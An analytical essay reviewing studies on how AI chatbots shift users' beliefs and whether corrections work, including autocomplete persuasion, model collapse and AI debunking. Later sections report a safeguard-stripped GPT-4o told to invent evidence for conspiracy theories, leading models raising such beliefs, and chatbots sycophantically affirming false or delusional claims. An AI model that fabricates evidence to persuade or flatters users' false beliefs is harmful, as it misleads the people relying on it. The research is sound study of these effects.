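This experiment comes closest to what Kidd and Birhane described, since it involves a product they named and a stereotype that product produces in ordinary use. The shift is modest, though. Glickman and Sharot measured it straight after the exposure and say that its duration is unknown. They also acknowledge that the question has no definitive right answer, so the result is clearer evidence that people moved towards the model's stereotype than that they became less accurate.

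People learn from good outputs in the same way. When Glickman and Sharot's participants estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving rightwards, an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that character descriptions from GPT-3.5 strengthened users' gender stereotypes when the descriptions reinforced those stereotypes, and reversed them when the descriptions challenged them. Repeated exposure is therefore a concern with biased models in particular, and a model less biased than its users could reduce their bias.

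### Suggestions that shift opinions

Other research tests whether language models influence opinions, which can't be marked right or wrong. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

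Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two follow-up experiments by Mor Naaman, a co-author of that study, and others at Cornell. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some received autocomplete suggestions in favour of it, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing a key. On a five-point scale, their attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote unaided. Even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions shifted. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the number of arguments people saw can't fully explain the shift.

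Weeks before the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people on topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The suggestions again shifted people's opinions. Warning them about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Warnings worked better on the invented disease. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) told some participants that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. While using the AI, these participants misclassified 13% of the tricky samples, compared with 29% for people told nothing about its accuracy. In a second experiment, a general reminder that AI can be biased roughly halved the errors people still made after the AI was removed. In a third,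 people with both the AI and a warning still made more errors than people with no AI at all.

The difference probably arises because someone who doubts a label can look at the cells again, while a person deciding whether felons should vote has nothing comparable to look at. If so, warnings should help most when users can check an answer themselves, but many people turn to a chatbot because they can't.

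The autocomplete studies don't fit Kidd and Birhane's argument exactly. A changed opinion on fracking isn't a false belief, and the researchers slanted the suggestions on purpose, whereas the article is about unintended faults. But the studies show that people can absorb a slant without noticing it, since most participants considered the AI reasonable and balanced.

### One model, many people

These experiments all measured individuals, but Kidd and Birhane are also worried about whole populations. The texting experiment gives a rough idea of why reaching more people could matter more than repeating a claim to the same person. Sending one person fifteen extra messages takes them from one exposure to sixteen, which is four doublings. Sending one extra message to each of fifteen people produces fifteen doublings, so total belief rises almost four times as much, though each person's belief rises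 only slightly.

People who use the same model can also pick up the same mistakes. If a thousand people each ask a different friend, their mistakes will mostly differ, and they can correct one another. If they all ask one model, many may come away with the same mistake and then hear everyone else repeat and confirm it. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the same concern about opinions: a biased model used by large numbers of people could shift a population's position on a policy.

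This part of the argument is mostly arithmetic, and it also applies to a popular textbook or a national broadcaster. It is stronger when everyone gets similar answers, but people use models from several companies, and one model can answer the same question differently for different users.

### Models that learn from models

Research on synthetic data, or training data produced by a model, supports Kidd and Birhane's predicted loop between generations of models, but only under certain conditions. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained successive models on the output of their predecessors and found that rare cases disappeared first, before quality declined more generally. This process, which they called model collapse, is bad for any group that appears rarely in the original data. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that they could avoid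 collapse by adding each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data.

The real web looks more like the second case, since older human writing stays online and developers can filter what they collect. But avoiding collapse doesn't remove bias. A stereotype could pass from one generation of models to the next without getting worse and still reach users each time.

People could also pass bias back to models. Helena Matute told Scientific American that she was very worried about a cycle in which AI makes people more biased and they go on to build more biased algorithms. Glickman and Sharot call their own result a feedback loop, but they followed it only from people to a classifier and back to people. They didn't train a second classifier on the more biased group, so it is unknown whether the bias would have kept growing. Their tests with artificial labels suggest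 that this would depend on how noisy the data were.

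## Whether a belief taken from AI is hard to correct

Kidd and Birhane's third premise is that even a wrong answer ends a person's curiosity, so a later correction has less effect. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants stayed biased after they stopped using the AI, and in the autocomplete studies, warnings didn't work. But no one in either set of studies refuted a specific false claim, which is what a correction usually does.

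### What Kidd's own experiments measured

The article supports this premise with two studies from Kidd's lab. In the first, *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning* (Martí, Mollica and colleagues, 2018), 552 adults tried to work out the meaning of an invented word, "daxxy". On each of 24 trials, participants saw an object, said whether it was daxxy, learned whether they were right, and reported whether they were certain what the word meant. Some of the hidden rules were simple (red things) and others were complicated (things that are red or small but not both). The researchers then compared how well participants' certainty was explained by their own record of right and wrong answers and by an ideal learner, a mathematical model that draws every inference the examples justify.

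Accuracy over the last five trials was the best predictor of average certainty, accounting for 58% of its variation. One measure from the ideal learner also predicted certainty well, and was worse than recent accuracy only when the researchers allowed for differences between people and between rules. In a second experiment, 577 people saw all the examples at once and got no feedback. Their certainty was still more closely related to their performance than to the ideal learner's measures.

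The study by Martí and colleagues helps explain how people become certain on poor grounds, but not what they do once they are certain. It didn't measure curiosity or test what happens when a false answer is retracted. If certainty depends on recent feedback, a run of negative feedback should lower it, which would make it easier to change than Kidd and Birhane suggest. But chatbot users often get no feedback on whether they are right.

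In the second study, *The role of prior knowledge and curiosity in learning* (Wade and Kidd, 2019), 87 adults answered 100 trivia questions, such as the name of Roy Rogers's horse. They guessed each answer, said how close they thought the guess was and whether they thought it was right, and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. They then saw the correct answer for five seconds, and later took a surprise test. Curiosity rose with how close people thought their guesses were (a correlation of 0.23) but hardly at all with how close they really were (0.09). Going by the reported coefficient, one standard deviation more curiosity also went with about 30% higher odds of remembering an answer.

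Kidd and Birhane cite this study when they say that a model's answer will resolve a person's uncertainty even if it is incorrect. But participants saw only correct answers and were not asked how curious they were afterwards. The main analysis also left out the most relevant trials, the 1,093 of 8,700 in which a participant was confident of a wrong answer and then saw the right one. Comparing later memory on those trials with memory on trials where the participant was not confident would have given some idea of whether people who feel sure learn less from a correction.

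The study also suggests that someone who is fairly sure of an answer may still be curious whether it's right. People were more curious when they thought their guess was right than when they thought it was wrong. An earlier version with 35 usable participants found the reverse. Wade and Kidd suspect the wording caused the difference, since the question was "Do you think your guess is correct?" in one version and "Do you know the correct answer?" in the other, but they say they can't tell for certain.

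So neither study involved AI or the retraction of a false answer. Kidd has closer support in a review that the 2023 article doesn't cite, *Learning with certainty in childhood*. In it, Baer and Kidd conclude that learners keep their existing beliefs when certain and look for more information when they feel uninformed. They add that how certain adults say they are predicts whether they will seek information and change their beliefs. This supports the general pattern but doesn't show how strong it is when the certainty came from a chatbot.

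### How too much trust slows a correction

A false belief can be slow to correct even in someone who stays curious. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not data.

Suppose a user thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a chatbot tells her it is true. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, but she thinks it is right 95% of the time, so she becomes 95% sure. An independent source, which she correctly believes is right 80% of the time, then tells her the claim is false. Because that source is right four times as often as it is wrong, her odds fall by a factor of four, from 19:1 to 4.75:1, and she is still about 83% sure. If she had judged the chatbot's reliability correctly, she would have been 80% sure after hearing from it and 50% sure after hearing from the second source.

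| Stage | Trusts the chatbot at 95% | Trusts the chatbot at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 50% | 50% |
| After the chatbot's answer | 95% | 80% |
| After one contradiction | 83% | 50% |
| After two | 54% | 20% |
| After three | 23% | 6% |

The overtrusting user needs three contradictions before she thinks the claim is probably false, one more than the other user. She reads every correction and weighs it properly. Her only mistake is trusting the chatbot too much, so a chatbot whose tone better matched its accuracy would help her even if she became no more curious.

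A loss of curiosity would delay correction further. If she assumed the correcting source was right only 60% of the time, one contradiction would leave her 93% confident in the belief. If half of users like her never saw the correction and the rest weighed it fairly, their average confidence would be 89%.

### When an AI does the correcting

The main evidence against the premise is a study of conspiracy beliefs, which ought to be among the hardest to change. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory they accepted and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, answering each person's reasons. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Across 2,044 believers, the treatment reduced belief by about 20%. The reduction was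 still there two months later and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

*Science* later published an expression of concern about the paper, but the result looks sound. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

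People might have been persuaded because they saw the AI as an authority. To test this, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran the procedure with 955 people and told some of them that they were talking to a human expert. Belief fell, with no significant difference between the conditions. Both labels imply knowledge, however, so the experiment shows only that the AI label had no special advantage over the expert label. It can't show how persuasive the same arguments would have been from someone with no claim to expertise.

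In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) then ran two experiments with 2,193 people to test which parts of the treatment mattered. It still worked when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. They suggest that people could do about as well as the AI if they had the same evidence available.

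The timing of a correction may also matter less than Kidd and Birhane expected. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that debunking worked on conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk soon after the events, before there was a large body of corrective evidence to draw on. People who went through the debunking after the first attempt on Trump were also less receptive to conspiracy theories about the second.

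These results count against the idea that people who have made up their minds can no longer weigh evidence. They fit better with a weaker version of the premise, that such people stop looking for evidence. Every participant had agreed to take part in a study, explained their reasons, and then read a reply written to answer them. The study therefore got participants to give the evidence the attention that, on Kidd's account, a satisfied user no longer gives. Ordinary corrections get less attention, and the meta-analyses cited in *Just the Facts* find that their effects are reliable but typically modest.

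Fixing a model is less than an ordinary correction, because nobody contacts the people who received the old answer. A company that stores its users' conversations could in principle send those people a correction. The debunking studies suggest that this would do some good if the correction gave reasons and people read it.

### Talking people into a belief and out again

Kidd and Birhane could reply that this evidence shows AI moves beliefs easily, and that it could move them away from the truth just as well. Later experiments largely support this. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited people much like Kidd's uncertain user for *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only participants whose belief was between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale.

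In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The researchers told it to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these changes wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory.

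The researchers then told participants that the AI might have used false information, and had a second chatbot rebut the first one's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to almost six points below where it had started. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief had risen by 11.9 points, and the correction lowered it by 15.4 points.

This experiment is the closest test of the third premise, and its result goes against it. People took a false belief from an AI and gave it up within the hour. But the conditions were about as favourable to correction as possible. The rebuttal came straight after the false claims, and the researchers took their last measurement straight after the rebuttal, so the experiment can't show how well a correction works when it comes weeks later, or how long its effect lasts.

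The researchers also discredited the source, which goes further than contradicting it. In the worked example, when a user learns that the chatbot's answer was worthless, her confidence drops from 95% back to 50% before she hears any evidence against the claim. If a source that is right 80% of the time then contradicts the claim, her confidence falls to 20%, below where she began. Beliefs in the experiment also ended below where they started. In most real corrections, people are told that a claim is wrong but not that its source had been making things up.

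And few participants were certain. Average belief rose from about 55 to about 69, while Kidd's point is about people so certain that they stop listening. One participant did become that certain. Their belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after they talked to the AI, then fell to 10% after the correction. But this is a single case, which the researchers picked out as an example.

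The same experiments show that a model's power to mislead depends partly on how companies build and instruct it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, and it still debunked about as effectively as before. It could still mislead a little by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. Three of four leading models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

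These figures may overstate what happens in ordinary use, because a chatbot that gets a date wrong doesn't usually go on to argue for it at length.

### Whether errors persist across a population

Kidd and Birhane go further and say that a faulty belief can pass among people "in perpetuity". The two works they cite offer little support for this claim. Kidd and Hayden's 2015 article in *Neuron* reviews research on curiosity, mostly in individual people and animals, and doesn't follow a false belief through a population.

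Thompson and Griffiths (2021) ran a more relevant experiment with chains of participants, in which each person inherited a solution to a search problem from someone earlier in the chain and tried to improve it. Chains ended up with worse solutions when the problem went against people's existing biases, so shared biases can hold back a whole chain of learners. However, these biases were the participants' own, not planted by an outside source. If the same is true of factual beliefs, a fabrication should last longest when it fits what people already expect, and one that doesn't might fade as people pass it on.

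A belief also has to be repeated to spread. In the last of their four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the AI, and to say how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. After the AI argued for it, that share rose by less than nine points with Claude and with Grok, and neither rise was statistically significant. People who had privately moved towards a conspiracy theory were apparently reluctant to support it publicly.

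That is encouraging about conspiracy theories, which can embarrass the people who share them. But there is no such embarrassment in sharing a made-up statistic or a wrong dosage, and people may repeat it without thinking.

### Errors that people can see

Another experiment from Kidd's lab suggests that people don't always stop at the first answer. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024), 122 children aged four to seven saw a series of statements that were either all true or included obvious falsehoods. They could then gather evidence before deciding whether a claim in an area they knew nothing about was true. The higher the proportion of falsehoods children had seen, the more evidence they gathered.

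The earlier statements were about animals and the new claim was about aliens called Zorpies, so the children were carrying over a judgement about how much to trust the digital platform itself. Lab Manager reports that children who had seen few false claims did almost no fact-checking.

An answer therefore seems to end the search mainly when people trust its source. The children could spot the early falsehoods because they knew something about animals, but Kidd's uncertain user usually doesn't know enough about her question to spot a chatbot's wrong reply. She could still test the chatbot on a subject she knows well and use what she learns to judge its other answers, as the children did.

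More accurate models could also make people less careful, since someone who has had fifty good answers in a row has little reason to check the next one.

Product design can lead people to do some of the checking that visible errors would otherwise prompt. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes a study in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical. Like the children's checking, this scepticism arises while people are still deciding what to believe, and prompting it may be easier than correcting a belief afterwards.

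### People who already lean towards a belief

Kidd's user has no opinion until the chatbot supplies one. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness by Sebastian Dohnány and colleagues, describes a user who already has a belief, perhaps a delusional one, and a chatbot that agrees with it. The user comes back with a stronger version, the chatbot adapts to that, and the two can reinforce each other over many conversations.

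The two cases need different remedies. Fewer fabrications and clearer signals of uncertainty would help the undecided user. The user with a fixed idea needs a chatbot that won't give in to him, since it could harm him just by agreeing, even if it invented nothing. His belief may also be harder to correct, because he has his own reasons for it and can return to the chatbot for more, whereas an undecided user's false belief about a date rests only on the chatbot's answer.

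The debunking studies mostly concern people of this second kind, since participants already believed their theories. That makes the results more impressive, because an idea someone has held for years should be harder to change than an answer they got last week. But the participants were members of the public taking online surveys, so the results don't show that a short conversation would help someone with a delusion as much.

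Chatbots vary widely in how readily they give in. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, reports a study of seven language models in which a false statement came up repeatedly within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed it, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the same statement. These rates may understate how often chatbots go along with a private suspicion, such as a user's belief that his neighbours are plotting against him, because a model has almost no text to draw on about it, whereas it has plenty about how many sides a square has.
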